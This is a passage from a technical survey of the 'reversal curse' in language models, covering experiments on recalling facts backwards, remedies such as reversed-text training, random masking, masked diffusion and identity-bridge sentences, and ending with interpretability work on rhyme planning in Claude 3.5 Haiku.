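The models succeeded when the prompt contained the fact. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed at least 96 per cent of the facts, and most reversed all of them. Even the smallest model reversed all of them in one of the two directions. The models could reverse a fact they were given, but they couldn't recall a learned fact when asked in the opposite direction.

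Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real facts by asking for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right parent 79 per cent of the time. They then gave it the 1,573 parents it had named correctly and asked for a child of each. They counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success, yet it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent of cases. That figure should be compared with 100 per cent, because GPT-4 had already answered the forward question correctly for every pair.

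This test is less controlled than the first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts appeared in which order in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private people. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, probably because few texts name the parent first and then the celebrity.

Newer models did no better on the invented celebrities. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six newer models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families. When the training sentences put the name first, no model scored above 4 per cent on questions that gave the description and asked for the name. The parent questions are harder to reuse because the 2023 paper prints some of the answers in both directions, so later models may have seen them in training.

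### Biographies learned from scratch

Pretraining might store facts more flexibly than fine-tuning, which adds a few facts to an already trained model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by training transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography started with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

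They then tested "inverse search", in which the model gets the facts and must name the person. The training data included the answers to such questions for half of the people (50,000), and the test covered the other half. The model almost never answered correctly, even on the easiest question, which supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name.

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the training text by giving each person five differently worded biographies, shuffling the sentences, and repeating the full name at the start of every sentence. They also used up to 50 times as much data and models 5.5 times as large. None of this improved accuracy on reverse questions. Accuracy improved only when they moved the name after some of the facts, but then the question runs in the same direction as the training text.

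Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. People would also find recalling the previous sentence hard, so the biographies are better evidence. They conclude that generative language models can't do inverse search at all unless the training data already contain the reverse order. Later experiments have found exceptions to this claim, but only a few.

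### When the options are in the prompt

Lin and colleagues repeated the invented-celebrity test using multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights when the question gave a description and asked for the name. The open-question scores measure how much of the right answer appeared in the response. Guessing among the four multiple-choice options would score 25.

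| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The other five models followed the same pattern. When given options, they could reverse the name-first facts but did little better than guessing on description-first facts, which they could recall well without options.

Lin and colleagues explain both results by the models' habit of starting from names. The options give the model four names, and it can recall the description that goes with each and compare it with the question. This works for name-first facts, because each recall runs in the trained direction, but not for description-first facts, which were trained in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering, that fact began with a name at least 70 per cent of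 the time. One model, which had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed a certain symphony, wrote that another man on the list was the composer and chose him.

Lin and colleagues take the name-first result as evidence that models understand that the two orders are equivalent, and that the weakness lies in backward recall. But a model that recalls forwards from each option does no backward recall. Its method resembles following every arm of a star graph from the start and checking which one reaches the end node, and it works only if the prompt supplies a short list of possible sources.

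A different way of scoring supports this reading. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the right name and three wrong ones without showing it the options, so the prompt contained no names from which it could recall facts forwards. The model scored near chance before fine-tuning and near zero afterwards, because it always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers in training.

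When Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model reversed nearly all the facts. This repeats the earlier GPT-3 result under harder conditions, because the model had to find the right fact among many.

They also found a case in which fine-tuning alone gave some reversal. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning, Gemini scored above chance on reversed facts, but well below its score with the articles in the prompt. The articles contained related facts that could point to the answer by another route. For example, a model that has to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" may also have learned that eagles have wings. Such associations could help with well-connected knowledge, but they give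 little help with isolated facts, such as who directed a particular film.

### Why the reverse question gets the same score for every answer

A very small model shows how forward training can leave the reverse direction empty. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyse a transformer with one layer. Its input is an entity *s* and a relation *r*, and it gives equal attention to both. The scores for all possible answers are

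scores = ½ W z*ₛ* + ½ W z*ᵣ*

where z*ₛ* and z*ᵣ* are the vectors for the entity and the relation, and W is a table of weights. Each entity has its own column, which the model uses when that entity is in the question, and its own row, which gives its score as an answer. The vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband", so the model doesn't have to learn that the relations are inverses.

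Suppose the training data contain only two facts, that Ann's husband is Ben and that Cora's husband is Dan. Gradient descent with small steps tends towards a table with the smallest nuclear norm (a measure of the size and complexity of W) among those that put each right answer ahead by a fixed margin. The proof's solution gives this table, multiplied by 12 to remove fractions.

| Score for | Ann | Cora | Ben | Dan | husband |
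|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Cora | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find Ann's husband, the model adds the "Ann" and "husband" columns. (The factor of ½ doesn't affect the order.) Ben scores 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else scores −3, so the model correctly answers Ben.

To find Ben's wife, the model takes the "Ben" column and subtracts the "husband" column. Ann and Cora each score 0 + 2 = 2, while Ben and Dan score −2. This narrows the answer to the wives but doesn't favour Ann over Cora. With three couples, the same calculation gives a three-way tie. Ma and colleagues prove that the wives tie for any number of pairs, provided that the smallest solution is unique.

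The tie arises because Ben and Dan appear in training only as answers. No training question uses their columns, so any non-zero weight there would make the table larger without improving any prediction, and the block that would link Ben to Ann stays at zero. Berglund and colleagues suggested much the same cause. An update on "A is B" depends on predicting B from A, so it can add information about B to the representation of A, but it does not encourage adding information about A to the representation of B.

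Ma and colleagues trained this one-layer model on ten pairs, and its weights matched the prediction. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples. It learned the forward facts perfectly, but its accuracy on the reverse questions stayed around zero. Adding sentences that map each person to themselves can fill the empty block, and one of the remedies in the next section is based on this.

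*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) considers whether models fail because of word order or because they haven't learned that words such as "father" and "son" are inverses. Ma's small model has the inverse relation built in and fails anyway. This shows that understanding the relation wouldn't be enough to prevent the failure, though it doesn't prove that large models understand it.

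Left-to-right prediction doesn't favour any particular order of facts. Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that reversing a whole corpus would give next-token training the same problem with the tokens relabelled. The direction of the failure should therefore depend on the order of the text, and it did for the invented celebrities, where training on description-first text reversed the failure seen with name-first text.

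### Entities that appear on both sides

The tie depends on the target never appearing in a question during training. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, removed that condition and got the opposite result with ordinary transformers and training. As in Ma's model, each entity had its own vector instead of a multi-token name. The data contained six pairs of inverse relations. For one set of entities, the model learned every fact in both directions. For a second set, it learned each fact in one direction, chosen at random, and was tested on the other.

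Wang and Sun report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right answer ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, ⅓ when it ranks third, and so on. Models of 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, and one-layer models did about as well as 18-layer models. Scores were mostly higher when the first set was larger, up to 100,000 entities.

Learning that relations come in inverse pairs can't be the whole reason for this success. Berglund and colleagues also included facts in both directions, though only 30 of them, and Allen-Zhu and Li included reverse questions about 50,000 people. Wang and Sun's design also puts each test entity in facts of all six relation pairs, with a random direction each time. The chance that training never uses the entity as an answer is at most one in 64, as is the chance that it never appears in a question. By contrast, the test names in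 the biographies always came before the facts. The invented celebrities also appeared on only one side of their facts, and Gemini's preference for names it had already produced suggests that appearing on both sides matters. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise conclude that reversal requires training in which the model has to predict the source.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary training no longer taught reversal, and they propose two reasons. One is that a transformer builds its representation of an entity in the early layers when the name is in the question, but in the late layers when the name is the answer. Nothing forces the two representations to match, so what the model learns about the entity in one role may not carry over to the other.

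The other reason is interference between similar names. Suppose two names activate the units of a layer with strengths α and β, and training needs to change the resulting vectors *a* and *b*. One step of gradient descent changes *a* by

−η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

where η is the step size and L is the loss. The first term is the change that *a* needs. The second is a change meant for *b*, and its size depends on the overlap α·β. If the overlap is 30 per cent of ‖α‖², then 30 per cent of *b*'s correction also lands on *a*. In a modified model that could learn reversal, performance dropped steadily as more entities shared the same tokens, as this explanation predicts.

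### Chains stored in the weights

Tracing back through several stored facts should be harder still, since each step needs a reverse recall. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* nevertheless reports success on star graphs. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on a single graph with up to 10,000 arms, using two kinds of example. One kind gave a node and asked for a neighbour, which taught the model all the links. The other kind, which covered 75 per cent of the arms, gave an end node and asked for the whole path from the start. The researchers then tested the model on the end nodes of the remaining arms, whose paths it had never seen as a whole.

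The model chose the right leading node for up to 100 per cent of the unseen arms, compared with 0.01 per cent for guessing among 10,000 arms. It could do so even when the leading node was the only training target in the path examples. Transformers of similar size fail on star graphs with as few as two arms when the links are in the prompt.

This success doesn't show that a model can trace back along links it has learned only forwards, because the training examples included every link in both directions. For the arm 4→8→2→7, for example, the model learned to answer 2 with 7 and 7 with 2. The researchers found this necessary on the large graphs, where a model trained on the forward links alone struggled to write paths in either direction. They attribute this to the reversal curse. Someone who wants a model to work backwards through a stored chain therefore has to train it on each link in reverse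 as well.

Even with both directions, the model doesn't seem to follow the links one at a time. If it did, it should learn the later nodes of an arm before the earlier ones, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless training. Instead, it learned the nodes in no particular order. The researchers propose that it stores the graph as a kind of map. They contrast two ways of scoring whether node *v* goes with node *u*:

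lookup table: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

map: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the lookup table, the node vectors Φ are arbitrary and W records which pairs are linked, so getting from 7 to 8 means looking up 2 on the way. In the map, the vectors encode the graph's structure. On the ten-node graph from the first section, nodes 9, 1 and 3 might have vectors close to (1, 0, 0), nodes 8, 2 and 7 close to (0, 1, 0), and nodes 5, 10 and 6 close to (0, 0, 1). Node 7 then scores about 1 with 8 and about 0 with 9 and 5, so comparing it with these three nodes finds the leading node in one step, however long the arm is.

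The trained vectors support this account. The end node and leading node of the same arm lay closer together than those of different arms, even on unseen arms and when the model had trained only on single links. When the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values, so that no map could form in them, the model still had not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data. These results fit Zhong and colleagues' analysis of another fixed graph, in which the model also needed no chain of look-ups at test time.

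The score Φ(u) · Φ(v) is the same whichever node comes first, so a model that stored links purely in this way would learn each one in both directions at once and have no reversal curse. Yet training on forward links alone failed on the large graphs. The researchers leave the cause open, but suspect that without reverse links in training, either the map is poorer or the model can't use it properly. Size may also matter, because on tiny graphs a map formed even when training used links in only one direction.

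A model can also go back through a stored chain by writing down an index. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one, and then reciting the verse with the new number. It can recall a number from its verse and a verse from its number because texts on the internet print verse numbers both before and after the verses. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* aren't numbered, so this method doesn't work for them.

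## Training methods that make facts retrievable in both directions

Most remedies for the reversal curse train the model to produce the source given the target, which next-token prediction on forward facts never requires. They differ in how they do this and in how well the training carries over to ordinary questions.

### Reversed copies of the text

The simplest arrangement is to train on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction and compared several ways of reversing a text:

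| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| As written | Marta Oval designed the Tessel Bridge |
| Word by word | Bridge Tessel the designed Oval Marta |
| Names kept whole | Tessel Bridge the designed Marta Oval |
| Random segments | Tessel Bridge / Oval designed the / Marta |

In the last version, a marker separates the segments, and the cuts fall in new places each time the text comes up.

All the reversed versions put the bridge before its designer. But the answer to "Who designed the Tessel Bridge?" has to begin with "Marta", and the copy reversed word by word trains the model to begin with "Oval". Golovneva and colleagues measured the effect with invented code names. The model learned every pairing forwards and half of them in reverse, and was then tested in reverse on the other half. The table gives the percentage it got right.

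| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward text only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus word-by-word copies | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Plus copies with names kept whole | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plus random segments of up to 2 words | 100 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Plus random segments of up to 5 words | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They saw the same effect on the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained with word-by-word copies named the surname 99.3 per cent of the time but never the full name. A model trained with names kept whole got the full name right 99.0 per cent of the time but the surname alone only 0.3 per cent, because it could produce the surname only after writing the first name. No version could name a person from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other facts,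 so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on ordinary text about the invented celebrities gave 0 per cent accuracy when the training sentences put the name first and the question asked for the name. Adding reversed copies that kept each name in its normal order raised accuracy to 89.7 per cent, and adding reversed copies that kept random segments of up to 25 tokens in order raised it to 99.0 per cent. When the training sentences put the description first and the question asked for the description, the random-segment copies gave 70.0 per cent and the name-preserving copies 6.0 per cent. The name-preserving method reverses most of the words in a description, so the model gets no practice in writing the description forwards after the name.

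The method also helped in pretraining on ordinary text, though less. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights, some on two trillion tokens of forward text and others on one trillion tokens in both directions, which takes the same amount of computing. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten attempts to name the celebrity, the forward model succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4 per cent. On nine standard benchmarks, the random-segment model averaged 48.8 per cent, compared with 49.4 for the forward model trained on twice as much text and 47.5 for a forward model trained on the same text.

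### Training only from right to left

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 and 7 billion weights on 435 billion tokens, entirely from right to left, and trained forward models of the same sizes for comparison. They report that reverse training resolves the reversal curse, but the evidence is a single output, in which the model was given "is the author of Harry Potter." and supplied "J.K. Rowling" in front of it.

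LEDOM was trained right to left, so getting from the second entity of a sentence to the first doesn't test reversal. The reversal curse in such a model would be a failure to get from the first entity to the second. Harry Potter's authorship is also a poor test because it appears online in both orders. Sahasrabudhe argues that left-to-right and right-to-left training face the same problem with relabelled tokens, which suggests that LEDOM moves the curse to the other direction. In the abstract of the July 2026 version of the LEDOM paper, Yin and colleagues replaced "natural resolution" of the curse with "structural handling".

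The reversed model was also worse at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 7-billion-weight version scored 39.1 per cent and its forward counterpart 57.3. Yin and colleagues make better use of it as a partner for a forward model. The forward model writes many answers to a problem, and the reverse model estimates how probable the problem is given each answer. The combined score, in logarithms, is

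(1 − λ) log *p*(answer | problem) + λ log *p*(problem | answer)

where λ sets the weight of the backward estimate. With 64 candidates per problem, this raised one mathematics model from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent on the AIME competition, which amounts to two more problems out of 30. The pair covers both directions, but neither model has learned to reverse anything.

### Predicting any part of a text from any other

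*The Factorization Curse* traces the failure to a choice that next-token prediction makes. The probability of two tokens occurring together can be split in two ways:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b* | *a*) = *p*(*b*) *p*(*a* | *b*)

The probability of *a* and *b* together can be split as *p*(*a*) *p*(*b* | *a*) or as *p*(*b*) *p*(*a* | *b*), and the true probabilities give the same result either way. A model that trains only on the first split can learn *p*(*b* | *a*) perfectly and still be very poor at *p*(*a* | *b*), because its training doesn't require the two to be consistent. A text of D tokens has D! such splits, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens, and next-token prediction trains one of them.

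The proposed remedy is to train on all the orders in which a text's tokens can be predicted. To do this, the experimenter hides a random selection of tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. BERT, an early masked language model, hid a fixed share of about 15 per cent. At that rate, all four tokens of a four-token name are hidden together only about once in 2,000 times, and otherwise the visible pieces help the model guess the rest. *The Factorization Curse* instead draws a new share between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. The whole name is then hidden one time in five, although the target is often hidden with it.

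In a test with invented keys and values, models trained on forward sequences scored 100 per cent in the trained direction and 0 in reverse, and adding token-by-token reversed copies to the training data changed neither score. Masking a fixed share of the tokens during training gave about 20 per cent in each direction, while masking a random share gave 100 per cent in both.

A model might pass this test by assuming that every relation runs both ways, as if "Alice likes Bob" meant that Bob likes Alice. The researchers therefore used chains A ⇒ B ⇒ C, in which the model had to give C for "B ⇒" and A for "B ⇐". With random-share masking, the model made no such mistakes. When trained on copies that swapped the entities without marking them as reversed, it gave the wrong entity in 44 per cent of cases. Putting a simple marker around the copies removed the problem.

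Random masking also helped models name a person from the birth date alone, a task on which training with reversed copies had failed. On biographies of 10,000 people, the model was right 68 per cent of the time. Golovneva and colleagues used 100,000 people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that random masks sometimes leave the birth date visible and hide most other facts, which gives the model practice on the test question. Learning was slow, and backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100 per cent.

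On Wikipedia passages, the gains were modest. Models with 100 million weights answered 7.9 per cent of backward questions correctly with random masking and 4.3 per cent with next-token prediction, but on forward questions they scored 11 per cent with random masking and 14 per cent with next-token prediction. The much larger Mistral 7B scored 21 per cent on forward questions and 5.2 per cent on backward ones after fine-tuning, which left its backward score roughly unchanged.

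Random masking also reached 100 per cent accuracy on star graphs with two arms, compared with 50 per cent for next-token prediction. This supports the claim that one change in training can help with both stored facts and chains in the prompt. The two gains may still have different causes, because hiding parts of the path also gives the model the easier look-ups that Frydenlund found helpful.

### Masked prediction in left-to-right models

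In most large language models, the causal mask stops a blank from using the words after it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, started with GLM, a family of models whose pretraining had included filling blanks from the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities, with the name first:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Same order | Reverse |
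|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next-token prediction | 69.3 | 0 |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Filling blanks | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next-token prediction | 72.0 | 0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Filling blanks | 63.3 | 74.0 |

Pretraining on text with blanks did not enable GLM to retrieve new facts in reverse when it learned them by next-token prediction. It could do so only if the fine-tuning also used blanks.

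Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama by removing its causal mask during fine-tuning and restoring it for the test. Llama's attention depends on how far back a token lies, and it had been trained only on earlier tokens, so they treated each later token as if it were the same distance back. Accuracy on the reverse questions rose from 0 to about 70%.

The masked fine-tuning that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, which follows an earlier method, leaves the network alone and changes the text. The training example for the fact A > B is

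```
___ > B    A > B
```

and the model trains on the second copy only. To write A at the start of that copy, it has to use the B in the first. Both directions of the causal mask problem disappear, because the target now comes earlier in the text than the source.

### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks, and they train by predicting randomly hidden tokens with no causal mask. They reverse facts better than left-to-right models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* finds that the usual explanation, their training objective, is incomplete. Training on "Ann's husband is Ben" includes filling the blank in "___'s husband is Ben", but the reverse question is "Ben's wife is ___", with the blank on the other side of Ben. Practice on the first doesn't obviously help with the second.

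The theory uses a model with one layer. The amount that a visible Ben adds to the score for Ann at the blank is

α × Y(Ann, Ben)

where Y is a table of how strongly each token supports each other token, and α is the attention that the blank pays to Ben's position. In most modern models, position affects attention but not the content that attention copies, so Y is the same wherever Ben stands. Filling the first blank raises Y(Ann, Ben), and the reverse question uses the same entry. Next-token training raises Y(Ben, Ann) instead and never changes Ben's column, which corresponds to the empty block in the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues.

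Answering the reverse question also requires a large enough α. The theory shows that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, but only under assumptions about the model's vectors that the researchers call an idealisation.

They tested the account by changing how small one-layer models encode position. The data were sequences of ten tokens containing one lower-case letter followed by its upper-case partner, and the models had to find the lower-case letter when the order was swapped:

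| Model | Trained order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, position added to the content | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| Diffusion, rotary encoding (affects attention only) | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| Diffusion, ALiBi encoding (adds a distance bonus or penalty to attention) | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Left-to-right | 99.8 | 0 |

The order of the results fits the theory. When position becomes part of the content, what the model learns about a letter in one place is harder to use in another.

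The researchers then fine-tuned five large models on facts stated in only one direction. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, and the others generate text from left to right. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions each model answered correctly. T-REx is a set of facts about entities and their descriptions.

| Model | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
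| LLaDA-8B | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream-7B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The parents and children are real people, so some answers may have appeared in the pretraining data. But the probability LLaDA assigned to the correct reverse answer rose steadily during forward-only fine-tuning, so at least part of its score comes from that fine-tuning.

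The theory covers how a model reuses a link between two entities, but not how it learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". The letter experiments contain no relations.

### The source has to be a target

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied which part of masked training helps models answer reverse questions, using the four data sets described earlier. Next-token prediction scored near zero on all four, while both kinds of masked training did better. On three of the sets, they also ran a version of masked training that never hid the source. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly.

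| Data set | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract facts (A > B) | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

They left out the fourth set, the nonsense hierarchy of categories, from the version that never hid the source.

The gap between the two methods on the language data is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, while the masked fine-tuning used Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

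The zero scores are more informative. In the version without hidden sources, the model still attended to the source and the target together in every example. In masked fine-tuning it even wrote the source in the second copy, but it could take the source from the first. No example required it to work out the source from the target. Forward retrieval failed in the same way. When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the source and the relation but never the target, the masked model scored 0 per cent on "A > ___", although B had been visible throughout training.

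On the abstract facts, they also varied which parts of a fact they hid. Hiding the source at least some of the time was roughly enough for masked fine-tuning, but the masked model succeeded reliably only if they hid both the source and the target.

The near-zero score for next-token prediction on the abstract facts is surprising because Wang and Sun's ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts under similar conditions, with one token per entity and many examples in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues don't compare the two results, and the difference remains unexplained.

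### One memory or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and read it either way, or store each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a single stored fact in the MLP activations at the position where the model produces its answer.

They first measured the angle between the activations for "A >" and for "B <", averaged over 20 facts. If the model stored both directions as one fact, this angle should be smaller than the angle between two unrelated facts. The angle was large in both kinds of model, and in the masked model it was about as large as for unrelated facts.

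The vectors for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be connected by a consistent step, much as the difference between "king" and "man" resembles the difference between "queen" and "woman" in some models. To test this, they took the difference between each fact and its reverse, and trained a linear probe to tell these from differences between unconnected facts. In masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't separate reversals from steps to unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. They conclude that under both methods, the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

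This evidence is suggestive at best. As Coda-Forno and colleagues point out, the probe can detect only linear steps, so it would miss a more complicated rule for reversing. The activations are taken just before the model outputs B in one case and A in the other, so they would differ even if both outputs drew on a single stored fact. The two analyses also give conflicting results about which method groups facts by their source. The distances suggest masked fine-tuning, while the probe suggests the masked model.

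A further test checked whether the models had learned only that A and B go together. The prompt "glon are more dangerous than ___" reverses the trained fact but keeps the same relation, so a model with only a loose association would answer "femp". None did. This test is easy to pass on the abstract facts, because every entity has its own fact for each relation, so "B >" already has a right answer from training. The nonsense comparisons give better evidence that the models distinguish the direction of the relation.

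### Sentences that map each person to themselves

Ma and colleagues wanted a remedy that needs no reversed text, masks or changes to the model. They add "identity bridge" sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Ann is Ann".

Without the bridge, their one-layer model learns that Ann's husband is Ben and Cora's is Dan, but the two wives tie when the question asks for Ben's wife. The identity sentences use a relation whose vector is zero, because "husband" and its opposite "wife" cancel out. Training then has to make Ann the best answer for Ann alone and Ben the best answer for Ben alone. The smallest table that puts every right answer ahead by at least 1 is, rounded to two decimals:

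| Score for | Ann | Cora | Ben | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Cora | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Ben | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

To find Ben's wife, the model subtracts the "husband" column from the "Ben" column. Ann scores −0.14 + 1 = 0.86, Cora scores −0.58 + 1 = 0.42, and Ben and Dan score below zero. This breaks the tie, so the model outputs Ann.

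No training sentence goes from a husband to his wife. The forward facts and the identity sentences force a gap of 1 between the right and wrong person in the other three blocks of the table, which go from wives to husbands, from wives to themselves and from husbands to themselves. Gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, and the norm is smaller if the husband-to-wife block partly follows the same pattern, here with a gap of 0.44. Ma and colleagues prove that the right wife scores higher than the wrong ones for any number of couples, provided that the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is unique. As in their proof of the tie, the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are set as opposites in advance.

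For a test on a real model, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with a billion weights on 100 couples, made by pairing real first names at random. For each couple, the training data contained these questions:

| Question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Ann's husband is? | Ben | 6 |
| The wife of Ann's husband is? | Ann | 1 |
| The name of Ben is? | Ben | 1 |

The model correctly answered about 50 per cent of test questions such as "The wife of Ben is?", compared with zero after training on the forward facts alone. A parent-and-child version gave a similar result.

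The score was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long, in line with Wang and Sun's finding that multi-token names hinder reversal. Changing the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, moved the score between 12 and 55 per cent.

The model also learned a shortcut from the second question in the table, whose answer is a name in the question. Early in training, it answered "The wife of Ben is?" with "Ben" almost every time. The rate of this error fell to about 10 per cent within 200 steps and then slowly rose again, competing with the right answer.

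### Does the bridge already contain the answer?

"The wife of Ann's husband is Ann" doesn't mention Ben or show who is married to whom. In that sense, Ma and colleagues are right that they never train on the reverse fact. But the sentence does train the model to produce "Ann" after "the wife of" followed by a description of Ben. The first question in the table teaches the model that this description refers to Ben. If the model comes to represent "Ann's husband" and "Ben" similarly, the second question trains something very close to the reverse fact.

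The plainer version of the bridge supports this reading. When the second question was "The name of Ann is?" instead, the model never learned to reverse, and it gave the copied answer "Ben" about 60 per cent of the time. The two versions are equivalent in the one-layer theory, but in the real model it wasn't enough for Ann to be the answer to some question. The question apparently had to resemble the one in the test.

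Ma and colleagues describe the successful version as out-of-context reasoning, or combining separately learned facts. If a model learns that Jon and Mike both live in Japan and that Jon speaks Japanese, it may infer that Mike does too. Here, "Ann's husband" and "Ben" share a name, and the model has learned that the wife of "Ann's husband" is Ann, so it infers that Ben's wife is Ann. The model does generalise, since it never saw the test question, but each step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it. A useful next experiment would give the bridge sentences for only half of the couples and test the other half. A model that had learned a rule for reversing should do well on both halves.

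### A rule for reversing, or another route to the answer

The evidence suggests that these methods train the reverse direction by another route, rather than teaching the model a general rule for reversing facts. A model with such a rule could reverse any new fact, however it learned the fact. GLM is the closest test of this. Although it was pretrained to fill in blanks, it scored zero on reversing facts that it learned by next-token prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token models also failed to reverse held-out facts after seeing thousands of others in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues report reverse pretraining only in combination with reverse fine-tuning, so their results don't test whether a model pretrained on reversed copies can reverse new facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

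Masked training gives the model practice, for each fact, in predicting the source from the target. The model still has to generalise, because it practises with "___ > B" and must then answer "B <", which has a different order and a different relation sign. It learns from other facts that the two prompts have the same answer, but it learns the link from B to A by training on that particular fact.

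To trace a chain backwards, a model therefore needs backward training on every link. All of the experiments here test only a single step back, so they don't show whether a model that has learned each link in both directions can follow several of them in one forward pass.

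## Signs of working backwards in large language models

Ordinary text seldom contains a puzzle with a marked start and end. Researchers therefore test whether models trained on it work backwards by looking at places where a later word restricts the earlier ones. Rhyme is the most studied case. A writer can choose the rhyme first and lead up to it, or start the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end. The finished couplet may be the same either way, so researchers have to look for evidence inside the model.

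### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

z = f(W₁ h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂ z + b₂

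where h is the vector that enters this part of the layer, the tables W and the vectors b are learned, and f typically sets negative values to zero. The list z is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any given text. Researchers call these entries features. Many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit", so people can label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

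The researchers used the active features to draw a feature circuit, a graph of how much each feature adds to each later one and to the next word. The graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, and it takes the attention weights as given, so they checked its predictions by changing features in Claude. They suppressed some features by pushing them below zero and injected others that belonged to a different text. Pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction like this is called steering.

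In the main example, the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's most probable second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended on "habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and injected "green" at each position in turn, which changed the last word only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line on the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

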